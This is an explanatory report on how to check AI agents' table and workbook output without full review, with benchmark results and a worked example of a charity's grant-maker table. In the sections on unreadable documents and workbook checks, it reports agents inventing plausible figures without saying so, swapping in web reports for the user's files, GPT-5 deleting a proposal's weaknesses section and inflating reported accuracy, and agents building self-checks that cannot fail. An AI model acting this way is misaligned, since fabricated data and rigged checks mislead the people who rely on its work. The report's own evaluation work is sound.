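# Checking the work of AI agents in data gathering and spreadsheet tasks without reviewing all of it

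## What is handed to an AI agent, and when is the result right?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as web search, code and file editing. People and small organisations now give agents clerical work that produces a table or workbook, such as collecting facts from websites or turning a folder of receipts into an expense sheet. The result can have thousands of cells, more than most users have time to compare with the sources. Checking it without reviewing all of it means judging from a limited review whether it is good enough to use.

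An agent works in a loop, which *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes formally for building tables. At each step, the model chooses an action based on the request and everything that has happened so far. Most actions are tool calls, such as a search or a file operation, and each call adds its result (a web page, a snippet, the output of a program) to the history. The last action delivers the completed table and ends the run. A user who opens only the finished file sees none of the steps that led to it.

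### Four kinds of job

In a data-gathering job, the agent searches the web and fills rows with what it finds. Huang and colleagues give the example of listing every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to 2025 with its date, city and venue, which comes to hundreds of rows. Each row is a distinct entity, and each column is an attribute the user asked for. The agent isn't given a list of the rows, so it has to work out which ones should exist, and the user often doesn't know how many there should be.

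Conversion starts from material the user already has. Anthropic's *Cowork*, the January 2026 launch post for the AI company's general-purpose agent, mentions a list of expenses made from a pile of screenshots. On a smaller scale, Google (2026) added a prompt to its Sheets program that turns pasted text into a table. In conversion tasks, the user often knows beforehand how many rows the result should have. TTIC's *Abstracts to spreadsheet*, a teaching demonstration from a computer science institute in Chicago, has an agent read 15 research abstracts and build a workbook with one row for each. Anyone who counts 14 rows in the workbook can tell that something has gone wrong.

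An agent editing an existing workbook can make mistakes in the cells that needed changing or alter cells that should have stayed the same. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* advises setting limits in the request, for instance by telling the agent to update only one tab, leave the formatting alone and summarise its changes.

The remaining job is to answer a question from a workbook. The agent leaves the cells unchanged and returns a number or a few sentences. For example, a user of Anthropic's Excel add-in can ask where the revenue figure in a cell comes from, and the reply links to the cells behind it. The answer is right if it follows from the workbook, but if the workbook is wrong, the answer will repeat the mistake.

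### The products

Some agents sit in a side panel of the spreadsheet program. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes an assistant that edits the workbook directly by default. Users can switch it to a plan mode, which sets out the approach before any change, or to a chat mode, which changes nothing. Copilot can also search the web and import data from other workbooks. OpenAI released a ChatGPT add-in for Excel as a beta in March 2026 and opened the Excel and Google Sheets versions to all plans on 5 May (*Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations*, 2026). In April, Google (2026) extended its Gemini AI model to build and edit entire spreadsheets in Sheets, drawing on the user's files, emails and chats as well as the web.

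General agents take on a whole assignment and return files. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says users can "step away, and come back to finished work". Cowork makes a plan, splits large tasks among several sub-agents, runs code, browses websites and produces Excel files with working formulas. OpenAI's counterpart, ChatGPT Work, can work on a project for hours. It has replaced "ChatGPT agent", which OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists as no longer available. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork AI agent is now available on mobile and web*, Anthropic says more than 90 percent of Cowork's use is outside software, and business operations, such as reconciling a quarter's spending, is one of the two biggest categories.

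Research tools are narrower. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025) describes an agent that scans many sources and returns a structured report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit its research plan and limit it to certain sites. Such a tool is better suited to finding grant-makers than to filling in thousands of cells about them.

### A table of 1,200 grant-makers

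Suppose a small charity wants to know who might fund it. It has an agent build a table of 1,200 local grant-makers from their websites and PDF reports. Each row has 8 fields: name, charity number, area covered, causes funded, largest grant, total given last year, next deadline and contact address. That makes 9,600 cells. The job is part gathering and part conversion, and the charity will later want to edit the table and use it to answer questions.

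The table can be wrong in at least eight ways.

| Kind of error | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The cell and its source disagree | Largest grant is £5,000 in the table and £50,000 on the website |
| Invented value | No source supports the value; the agent could not find or read the real one | A deadline of 31 March for a foundation that publishes none |
| Misattributed value | A real value from the wrong source, year, entity or field | The total for 2023 in the column for last year |
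| Missing row | An item that belongs is absent | A village trust with no website of its own |
| Extra row | An item that does not belong is present | A foundation that gives only abroad |
| Duplicate | One item appears twice | The same trust under its full name and its initials |
| Damaged format | The content is right but its form breaks later use | "£5k" sits in the column as text and drops out of every sum |
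| Wrong formula | The formula does not compute what the heading promises | A total that stops at row 1,150 |

Invented and misattributed values are also wrong values, but they have separate names because they differ in how easily a check catches them. Someone who looks for the invented deadline on the foundation's website won't find it. The misattributed total does appear in a real annual report, so a hurried checker may well see the number and mark it correct without looking at the year.

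*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent set-ups on 16 office tasks. One agent could not extract the figures from scanned bills, so it put plausible made-up numbers into an Excel sheet without mentioning this anywhere, even in its own reasoning. Another had trouble reading the company reports that the user had supplied as PDFs, so it looked for reports on the web instead. Those reports were public, so the switch may have done no harm, but with a charity's private files the agent would have filled the table from the wrong source. The agents ran on 2025 models, and these examples don't show how often such errors happen now.

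The made-up bill figures are a silent error, meaning they produce no warning, blank or visible oddity. A blank would have been better, because the charity can follow up a cell marked as missing but has no reason to follow up a plausible date. In the TTIC demonstration, the agent is instructed to write NOT STATED wherever an abstract lacks the information, and it did so in four cells of the run shown.

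Formulas are a separate problem because a faulty one can show the right number. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on financial workbooks and graded the formulas separately from the accuracy of the results. In one workbook, an agent had to add up four quarters for a running annual figure and used a window that was off by one quarter, but the quarterly values were so close together that the result still matched the expected one. In another, an agent filled the output columns of a simulation of more than 1,000 rows with correct numbers it had computed elsewhere, and left no formulas. This doesn't matter to a reader who needs the figures only once, but they won't update if a colleague later changes an assumption.

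Even a single cell needs a rule for what counts as right. When training their system, Huang and colleagues compare cells with a reference table using rules that depend on the type of content. They require an exact match for some cells, allow a tolerance for numbers, compare web addresses in a standard form, and use a language model to judge the meaning of free text. The charity needs similar rules, though they can be simpler. It might accept "Smith Trust" for "The Smith Trust" and a yearly total to the nearest thousand pounds, but a charity number has to match digit for digit.

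### Precision, recall and the unit of counting

Missing and extra rows need their own measures. Suppose ten grant-makers in a small town meet the charity's criteria, and the agent returns eight rows for the town, six of which are among those ten. Precision is the share of returned items that belong in the answer, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of items belonging in the answer that the agent returned, here 6 out of 10, or 60%.

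Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is low when either precision or recall is low. An agent that returned a single correct grant-maker for the town would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, while F1 is about 18%. But F1 doesn't show which of the two is lower. Precision of 60% with recall of 75% gives the same F1, 0.67, as precision of 75% with recall of 60%. Missing rows are much worse for the charity than extra ones, because a missing row may mean a lost grant, while an extra row means a wasted letter.

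How good the results look also depends on whether one scores cells, rows or whole tables. Huang and colleagues report all three for their system on WideSearch, a test made up of data-gathering tasks. The system had an F1 score of 80.12 out of 100 on single items and 63.53 on whole rows, and it got the whole table right in 38.50% of its attempts.

The charity's table shows why. Assume that 1% of its cells are wrong (measured rates vary a great deal from task to task) and that errors strike independently. Then:

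- 96 of the 9,600 cells are wrong.
- A row is fully right with probability 0.99 to the power 8, about 92%, so some 93 of the 1,200 rows contain at least one error.
- The whole table is right with probability 0.99 to the power 9,600, about 1 in 10 to the power 42, which is practically nil.

An agent would have to get no more than about one cell in 14,000 wrong to have an even chance of producing a flawless table. A charity that insists on a perfect table will practically never get one from an agent that fills in 99% of cells correctly.

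Errors in different cells are often not independent. If about a fifth of the cells on WideSearch had failed independently, a table of only 20 cells would have been entirely correct about 1% of the time, and many of the tables are far larger. The actual success rate was 38.50%, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the tables. The same can happen among the charity's rows. Its 96 wrong cells could fill 12 whole rows, perhaps because the agent misread one PDF, and then 99% of rows would be right. If each wrong cell were in a different row, 96 rows would be wrong. The row error rate could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 8% with the same cell error rate.

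### The cost of full review

In a full review, a person compares every cell of the result with its source. The makers' advice leans toward full review. OpenAI warns that outputs "may be incomplete or incorrect" and asks users to review formulas, calculations, citations and changed cells before relying on them. Anthropic recommends against using its Excel add-in for final client deliverables without human review. Neither company explains in this advice how to fully review a table of 9,600 cells.

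At 20 seconds a cell, the review takes about 53 hours, or seven full working days. Checking a figure deep in a PDF report probably takes longer. At a minute a cell, the review takes 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work.

Agents have sped up filling cells more than checking them. Google (2026) reports that Fill with Gemini, a feature that completes columns in Sheets, was nine times as fast as manual entry on a 100-cell task in a study with 95 participants, but it gives no figure for checking. Wang and colleagues found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed. Yet people who relied on AI for a whole task worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used none, in part because they spent time verifying and correcting its output. The paper's percentages imply that this group included only about three of the 48 workers, and those three may have been less skilled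 to begin with, so the slowdown is only weak evidence.

A small charity does not have 53 hours for this, and even full review would miss some errors, because people overlook things and comparing existing cells cannot reveal a missing row. The charity can aim for a residual error rate (the share of cells or rows still wrong after all checks and corrections) that is low enough for the use and known with stated confidence, such as "with 95% confidence, no more than 2% of the contact addresses are wrong." The 95% describes the method, meaning that if the charity drew many fresh samples and calculated a limit from each, at least 95% of those limits would hold. The number of rows it must check depends on the limit and the confidence it chooses.

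The right limit on errors differs by column. In a mailing to all 1,200 grant-makers, a 2% error rate means 24 letters go to wrong addresses, which the charity can accept. Twenty-four wrong deadlines are more serious, although someone will open the foundation's website before applying and may notice the mistake in time. Any such limit covers only the rows in the table, so the charity needs a separate estimate of recall, based on evidence from outside the table, to account for grant-makers the agent never found.

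## How often do agents get these tasks wrong?

Researchers measure error rates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. An agent produces a table or workbook, and a program, often with help from another AI model, compares it with a reference version. The results vary so much by type of task that an overall average would mean little. In 2026 the best agents get most cells right when they gather facts, and they solve most of the easier financial workbooks. On the harder benchmarks, most of their files still contain at least one error.

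### Gathering facts from the web

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark on which Huang and colleagues later tested their system. It has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, developed from real user queries. One task is to find the minimum grades that 16 American and Australian universities require of applicants to a master's programme in civil engineering. Most tasks have far larger answers. A complete table averages about 940 cells in the English tasks and about 2,000 in the Chinese ones, and nine tasks need more than 5,000.

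The scoring program first checks that it can read the table and that its columns are the ones requested. If either check fails, the whole answer gets zero. The program then uses a key column, such as the date of a concert, to pair the agent's rows with the reference rows, which exposes missing and extra rows. Finally, it compares the paired rows cell by cell to produce the three scores that Huang and colleagues reported, for cells, rows and whole tables. When human experts marked 200 answers by hand, they agreed with the program about 98% of the time.

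In 2025 the best system, OpenAI's o3 model directing several sub-agents, got 5.1% of the tables entirely right. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, published newer figures on its results page, *WideSearch* (2026). In an August 2026 run on 100 of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on individual cells.

| Who filled in the tables | Cells (F1) | Rows (F1) | Tables entirely right |
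|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone, 2025 | 52.6 | 34.0 | 4.5% |
| o3 with sub-agents, 2025 | 57.3 | 37.8 | 5.1% |
| One person, 2025 | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 84.0 | not given | 21.0% |
| The system of Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 38.5% |

The human scores come from ten people who each worked on two tasks alone, with no time limit and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. A success rate of 20% therefore means four tables out of 20, and with so few tables the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. This rough comparison suggests that a good agent now fills in such tables about as accurately as one careful person. It is also much faster. In a separate study of 100 of the tasks, people took 2.33 hours on average and consulted 44 web pages, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.3 minutes and cost 83 cents. Wong and colleagues report that several people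 who cross-check each other's work can get nearly every table right, given enough time.

An F1 score for cells counts missing cells as well as wrong ones, so it differs from the share of delivered cells that are correct. OpenRouter publishes one run that shows the difference. The task was to list the abortion clinics that operated in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, with their counties, addresses, phone numbers and Saturday hours. The reference table has 30 cells, in six rows and five columns. The model, which could search only once, returned three rows, and 14 of their 15 cells were right. The wrong cell gave a clinic that is closed on Saturdays the same hours as the clinic in the row above.

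Precision was therefore 14 out of 15, or 93%, and recall was 14 out of 30, or 47%. Together they give the published F1 score of 62.2%. Anyone who read that score as accuracy would expect about six of the 15 cells to be wrong, when only one was, and would not know that half the clinics were missing.

Wong and colleagues found the same imbalance in the 2025 results, with recall well below precision in every part of the benchmark. They name incomplete searching as the main weakness. This was partly because the models did not split a broad request into enough searches, and partly because they gave up after a failed search instead of trying a different one. If this still holds, the cells in a delivered table are somewhat more accurate than the F1 score suggests, and the list of rows is less complete.

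### The same model with different search tools

A model's score depends heavily on the tools it is given. OpenRouter tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model related to Sol, with several search providers and search limits. With one search through one provider, Luna scored 67.9% for cells and completed 8.5% of the tables. With up to 25 rounds of searching through another provider, it scored 83.4% and completed 22%.

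OpenRouter's models saw only excerpts from search results and couldn't open full pages, so the company expects them to score lower than complete agents, though this isn't guaranteed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Web$hell*, ran the same Luna model on 100 WideSearch tasks with four search-based set-ups that could read the text of web pages, and the average score for cells was only 65.8%. The two tests used different search engines and settings for how long the model reasons, so comparing them doesn't show how much full pages help. They do show that knowing which model a product uses is little help in predicting how well the product will fill in a table.

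The questions have been public since 2025, so a model may have learned some of the answers in training, which would inflate its 2026 score. The scores may also understate what the newest models can do, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger ones since August.

In OpenRouter's figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored only 68.2% for cells, nearly 16 points below Sol, but completed almost as many tables (20.2%). Its failures must therefore have been larger when they happened. It may have left out whole blocks of rows or returned tables that the program couldn't read. This matters more than the average to someone checking a single table, because that table could be nearly perfect or missing a large part of its contents.

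### Finding the names and filling in the rest

*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) separates finding the right entities from filling in facts about them, two tasks that WideSearch scores together. The benchmark has 228 Korean tables of about 19 rows, each covering a closed set such as the teams in a league or the low-cost airlines that fly in Korea. An AI agent built the reference tables. A second agent then had to arrive at nearly the same list of rows from the question alone, and a separate pass looked up the attributes again and dropped any column where the values disagreed. A native speaker checked a sample. Since AI did most of the checking, the reference tables may still contain some errors.

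Jeong tested twenty agents, each with one attempt per table and a limit of thirty steps. They usually found the entities but often got something wrong about them. In the example Jeong gives, the F1 score was 92.8 for names and 53.7 for entire rows. Dividing the second score by the first implies that about 58% of the rows the agent found were right in every cell. The tables average 3.4 facts per row besides the name. If each faulty row had only one wrong cell, roughly 12% of those facts would be wrong, and more would be if some rows had several.

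Accuracy fell as the tables got wider and when the rows formed a grid. For example, in a table of every province's winner in each of two elections, missing one province removes more than one row. More searching and spending didn't close the gap between names and rows.

The charity will probably see the same pattern, since its table has eight columns and many of the values are on different pages. Its list of names may be worse than Jeong's, because a football league has an official list of teams but there may be no such list of local grant-makers.

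Accuracy also varied by type of column, with dates and names usually right and free text marked wrong most often. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because Jeong's program matches free text fairly strictly and can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. A similar problem arose with numbers during development, when a simple comparison would have marked "12,742 km" wrong against a reference value of "12742". In the charity's table, the column for causes funded is the most exposed to both agent errors and scoring problems, because an agent may describe a foundation's aims badly and two people may disagree about whether it did.

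### Working in existing workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests agents on editing business workbooks. Finance experts took complete workbooks based on company reports and other business data and removed parts or planted errors. An agent then had to restore each workbook. The 321 tasks average 11.8 sheets and 593.5 cells to change. Two other experts independently solved each task to make sure it had only one right answer.

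The benchmark has two scores. One is the share of cells needing a change that the agent sets to the right value. The other counts a task as solved only if every cell in the workbook is right, including those the agent should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, did best among eight models.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average cells to change | Those cells right | Workbooks entirely right |
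|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 97 | 66 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Completing a financial model | 100 | 1,165 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and repairing errors | 100 | 657 | 50.4% | 12.0% |

An AI judge graded the remaining 24 tasks, which were charts, against a list of requirements, and Opus met 62.5% of those requirements. Its overall score was 34.89%. The templates are closest to what a small organisation might ask for, and the best model made at least one mistake in nearly half of them.

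The instructions in the repair tasks don't say what is wrong or where, much like a request to look over a finished workbook and fix any errors. The 12% therefore suggests that relying on such a request as the only check is risky. The kind of error mattered a lot. Opus corrected 86.6% of the affected cells when a number had the wrong sign, but only 45% when the units didn't match. Formulas that display an error code such as #REF! were the hardest to repair, even though anyone can see the error. No model corrected more than 22.3% of those cells, probably because the cause is often in another sheet.

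The researchers had a coding agent sort Opus's failed runs into six types. The two most common were looking at too little of the workbook before acting and choosing the wrong cells to change. In one banking workbook, Opus had to fill six groups of empty cells. It wrote formulas from general financial knowledge, such as book value per share as total equity divided by the number of shares. These were standard formulas, but they referred to the wrong rows of the workbook, and only 4.1% of the cells were correct.

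Finished spreadsheet products did no better than these models did in the researchers' own set-up. Human operators tried four of them on a subset of 30 hard tasks, and the best, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4%. Thirty tasks are too few to rank the products. The models are also several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher.

### Building a workbook from scratch

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) is the successor to the benchmark by Yen and colleagues. The models it tests include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. In each of its 101 tasks, an agent receives instructions, input data and a set of questions, and must build the entire financial workbook that answers them. The longest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours.

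The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex program, passed 16% of the tasks. To pass, a workbook must have correct numbers and meet nearly all of more than a hundred criteria for layout, clarity and ease of reuse, which is more than many users need. Judged on the numbers alone, the top agents solved most of the easy tasks, and the best scores were 59% on tasks of medium difficulty or above and 45% on the hardest group. This grading is still strict, because one wrong answer fails the whole task, and one task has 130 questions.

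An AI judge graded most of the criteria, so its errors affect the pass rate. Human experts graded 12 of the workbooks for comparison. The judge wrongly reported a fault in 1.8% of the cases where the experts found none, and it missed 11.1% of the faults they found. To allow for false alarms, the researchers let a workbook pass with a few violations. They treat the 16% pass rate as an upper limit because the judge misses real faults more often than it reports false ones.

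Poeltl and colleagues also examined every attempt with wrong numbers to find the cause. The agent had misread the instructions in 44% of cases, for example by paying a full monthly salary twice a month. Another 28% came from poor professional judgment, such as comparing a profit figure that includes other income with a budget figure that leaves it out. Technical failures, such as workbooks with every answer cell blank, made up 15%. In 11% the agent understood the task but built the model wrongly, in one case leaving out the last of 46 loan payments. The last 2% were implausible results that should have been caught, such as a market in which more than 100% of customers used a product.

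Misreadings and poor judgment account for 85% of failures among the stronger agents (Claude and GPT), compared with 52% among the weaker ones. Blank cells and broken formulas, which a user can notice without knowing the right answer, are becoming rarer. The remaining failures are often well-built workbooks that answer a slightly different question from the one asked.

A task about a company's daily accounts over ten years shows how easy such a mistake can be to make. One question was how much cash had come in from shareholders. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave 933.6 million, the balance of the shareholders' capital. Only Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed the task because the model it built had fixed dates and broke when the inputs changed substantially.

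The agents often added their own checks to the workbooks, but many of these could hardly fail. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which an average always does. Dozens of workbooks from several agents had a summary cell that could show "OK" even when some of the checks it summarized were broken. In one of them, the formula counted only cells containing the word "FAIL" and ignored Excel's error codes.

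The choice of product affected the numbers less here than in web search. Poeltl and colleagues found that the same model reached similar accuracy in different commercial products, although its overall pass rate varied a great deal. A charity that mainly wants correct totals may therefore gain little by switching to another product with the same model.

### Converting and editing a file again and again

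A table usually changes after the agent first delivers it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested what happens to a document over a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of text document, including accounting ledgers, recipes and Python code.

Every task comes as a pair of instructions, one for an edit and one for its reversal. With the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation, for instance, a model splits the file into separate files by type of expense, and then merges them back in order of date. Other tasks convert the ledger's amounts to euros or rewrite it in the format of a different bookkeeping program. A perfect model would end up with the document it started from, so the researchers don't need a reference answer for each edit. If *s* is the original document and *ŝ* is the version after *k* edits,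 or *k*/2 round trips, the score is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where the similarity *sim* runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that nothing of substance has changed. The researchers wrote a separate similarity function for each kind of document. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect.

Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits. By the end, the three best had lost about 25% on average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1% and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%. Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning the code practically intact. Gemini scored at least 98%, the researchers' threshold for trusting a model with such work, in 11 of the 52 fields.

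About 80% of the loss came from a few bad steps, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points in a single round trip, while many other steps left the document almost untouched. GPT 5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones tended to corrupt it, which is harder to notice because the document stays about the same length.

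The damage was worse in longer documents. After 20 edits by GPT 5.4, a document of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) scored 91.4%, while one of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9%. Removing unrelated files raised the model's score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Edits that reorganise the whole document, such as splitting it or sorting its contents into categories, did more damage than local changes.

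The researchers also gave four of the models tools to read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT 5.4. One reason is that the models often rewrote files themselves when they could have used code to change them. Another is that Laban and colleagues left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where code protects the data best.

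Microsoft, where Laban and his co-authors work, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between the steps. The tools were simpler than those in commercial products, which can add checks, and the study didn't measure whether users got a useful result. Microsoft therefore warns against reading the figures as a measure of a model's overall ability. It doesn't withdraw them, and gives the loss for strong models as 19% to 34% over 20 edits.

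Microsoft sells such products, so it benefits from a lenient interpretation of the results, but its points about the design are fair. The models tested also date from March 2026 or earlier, and models had been improving quickly until then. OpenAI's GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored only 14.7%.

For the charity, the risk depends on how the agent makes a change. An agent that rewrites the whole table to tidy one column puts all 9,600 cells at risk, while a short program that changes only that column leaves the other columns alone. At five tokens a cell, the table comes to 48,000 tokens, several times the largest document in the study. The study's documents are also all plain text, so its scores don't include the errors an agent makes when it reads a scanned receipt or a table in a PDF.

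### From benchmark scores to the charity's table

The charity can't use any of these scores directly as an estimate of its cell error rate. The scores that require an entire file to be right are the most misleading. In SpreadsheetBench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% of the financial models entirely right, and each required changes to an average of 1,165 cells. If errors in different cells were independent, a cell error rate of 0.09%, or about one wrong cell per workbook, would produce that result. The measured cell error rate was 10.3%, more than a hundred times as high.

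The two figures are so far apart because the errors come in groups. A wrong formula near the start of a financial model makes every cell that depends on it wrong.

The choice of tasks also affects the scores. WideSearch excludes every task that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages, and about half of the tasks in MBABench-2.0 are in its two hardest groups. Agents should therefore do better on an everyday request, such as turning 15 receipts into a list, than these figures suggest. But the charity's job is larger than nearly all the WideSearch tables. WideSearch also includes only public facts that don't change over time, whereas a grant-maker's next deadline changes every year and may appear only in a PDF.

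The earlier example assumed that 1% of the charity's cells were wrong, which now looks optimistic for a first version that nobody has checked. The Fresno table had one wrong cell in 15, and Jeong's example implies an error rate of at least 12% for the facts beside the names. At a 10% error rate, 960 of the charity's 9,600 cells would be wrong, spread over anywhere from 10% to 80% of the rows, not counting the grant-makers missing from the table.

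## How do the mistakes arise, and why does the table still look right?

To build the charity's table, an agent has to interpret the request, find the right organisations and documents, read the values, move them into rows and save a file that a spreadsheet program can open. It can make a mistake at any of these steps, and most mistakes leave an ordinary-looking value in the cell.

### An unclear request

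One of the charity's columns is the total given last year. "Last year" could mean the calendar year, the tax year or each foundation's own financial year, and "given" could mean grants paid or grants promised. An agent can ask which meanings the charity wants, or it can choose them without saying so and apply them to all 1,200 rows.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured how often agents ask clarifying questions. They first studied requests that three junior researchers had sent to a research agent and then reworded because the answer wasn't good enough. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information, most often about scope, such as the period, place or population. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents: GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller models trained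 for research.

When only the scope was missing, each agent asked about it in at most 1.7% of its runs on every benchmark. In 57% to 97% of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark, the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. In nearly all the other runs, it stated an assumption and carried on. When all the key details were removed, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents asked in at most 2%.

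Without those details, the answers scored 26% to 65% lower on what the full question had asked for. Yet for the two agents that cite sources, the sources supported the claims about as often as before. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the mention of surgery was removed, the answer was mostly about patients who cough up blood from the lungs. Similarly, each total in the charity's table could match a real annual report but cover the wrong twelve months.

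Newer models may ask questions more often. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes stopped to ask a question, and the run could end without a report because nobody was there to answer. When a user is there, the interruption is probably worth it, because *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an unclear goal raises an agent's success rate by about 15 percentage points.

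Later requests can be just as unclear. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the example of an agent that takes "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a blank in it. In the charity's table, that would remove every foundation that publishes no deadline.

### The wrong organisation or the wrong figure

Small foundations often have similar names, and an agent can easily pick the wrong one. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026) compared three systems that collect facts about African businesses from the web. The researchers looked for the causes of 30 failed claims drawn at random. Eleven came from a pipeline of agents, and ten of those were about the wrong firm. The pipeline checked each firm it found, but no step confirmed that it was the one the user had named. In six of the failed claims, the city given for a firm was a place that the page mentioned for another reason, such as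 the location of a factory or a shop.

The order of search results can also cause mistakes. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a simulated shop where two customers matched the same lookup. Agents wrote to the wrong customer's account when the lookup returned that customer first, and did so less often when it showed every match. The charity's agent could make a similar mistake if a search engine lists a large St John's Trust above the small local one.

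When an agent matches a name to the wrong organisation, the mistake is hard to spot afterwards. *Time and Space* (2026), which deals with personal assistants, points out that a wrong link between a name and a person looks the same as a right one once the software has stored it. If the agent picks the wrong St John's Trust, the charity number, area, address and yearly total will all belong to that trust, so they will agree with one another.

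An agent may also find the right organisation but take a figure from the wrong year. *LifeSearch* reports that some agents used current web data even when the request named an earlier period. Agents can also give outdated information when a search fails and the model falls back on what it learned in training. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on 94 tasks from seven companies, attributes about 30% of the failures in its research tasks to this fallback. When asked about Harvey AI's latest funding round, which raised $160 million at a valuation of $8 billion, Claude Opus 4.6 described an older round at a valuation of about $3 billion and did not warn that the information might be out of date.

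Sometimes several published figures could fit the same cell. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined an agent that used the web to answer questions about company accounts. The agent scored zero on 38 of 50 questions, usually because it had the right company but the wrong figure. In one case, administrative expenses were $10.1 million in the official filing and $76.3 million on the web, where the number included discontinued operations. Adding the financial year to the question didn't solve the problem. A foundation's own report and a directory website could similarly give different totals for its grants.

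### Unreadable documents and invented values

In the study with the made-up bill figures, Wang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task and let them use any software. The four agent set-ups were ChatGPT agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on GPT-4o and on Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, administrative computation, writing and design, and a program scored each result at several checkpoints. The researchers also recorded what the people and agents did and grouped the actions into steps to compare how they worked.

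People scored 84.6% on average, and the agents scored between 34.5% and 53.0%. The paper's text gives the gap as "32.5–49.5%", which must mean percentage points, because the agents scored 37% to 59% lower in relative terms. The scores actually differ by 31.6 to 50.1 points, so the text is slightly off. On the four administrative tasks, which include matching invoices and are closest to the charity's job, the best agent, Manus, came much closer to people, scoring 67.4% to their 71.5%. The weakest set-up scored only 29.5% on these tasks, and four tasks are too few to support a strong conclusion.

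The agents usually got far into a task whether or not their work was right. Manus got 86.4% of the way through on average, measured against the steps people took, but its score was 53.0%. A finished file is therefore weak evidence that its contents are correct.

In the bill task, the reconstructed record of the agent's steps included a script that extracts data from five receipts, but the agent had made up five entries and exported those to Excel. When the researchers gave it the steps that people had followed, it opened the bills one by one, recorded the figures, combined them in a spreadsheet and got the task right. It could evidently read the bills with the right approach. The agent that replaced the user's PDF reports with others from the web also carried on with a substitute.

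Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this behaviour. If training rewards an agent for producing an output, regardless of the steps it took or the quality of the result, the agent gets a higher reward for a spreadsheet full of plausible numbers than for reporting that the bills are unreadable. The study did not test this hypothesis.

Other results fit this explanation. In *AlphaEval*, when a purchasing task had no solution that met all the requirements, most responses offered a "best effort" solution instead of reporting that none existed. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), GPT-5 was asked to ensure that a proposal would be accepted, and it deleted the section on weaknesses and raised the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. But these cases may also have a simpler explanation, that the request itself demanded a result. A charity that tells its agent to fill in every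 cell makes a similar demand.

### Moving values into the table

Once an agent has the right values, it can move them with a program or retype them. A program copies each value exactly, but a model that retypes a table generates every digit again and can change a digit or skip a line. This helps explain the damage Laban and colleagues found in documents after repeated edits. If the agent skips one value in a column, all the values below it may move up a row and end up next to the wrong foundations.

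Values can also end up in the wrong place when an agent combines several documents. In *AlphaEval*'s finance tasks, agents read the right numbers but put some of them in the wrong row or column, for instance by swapping the revenues of two companies. They misplaced about 5% of the numbers in tasks with fewer than 20 data points and about 25% in tasks with more than 100. The charity's table has 9,600 values, but an agent that fills in one foundation at a time places only eight at once. It should make fewer of these errors than an agent that collects hundreds of figures and enters them all at the end.

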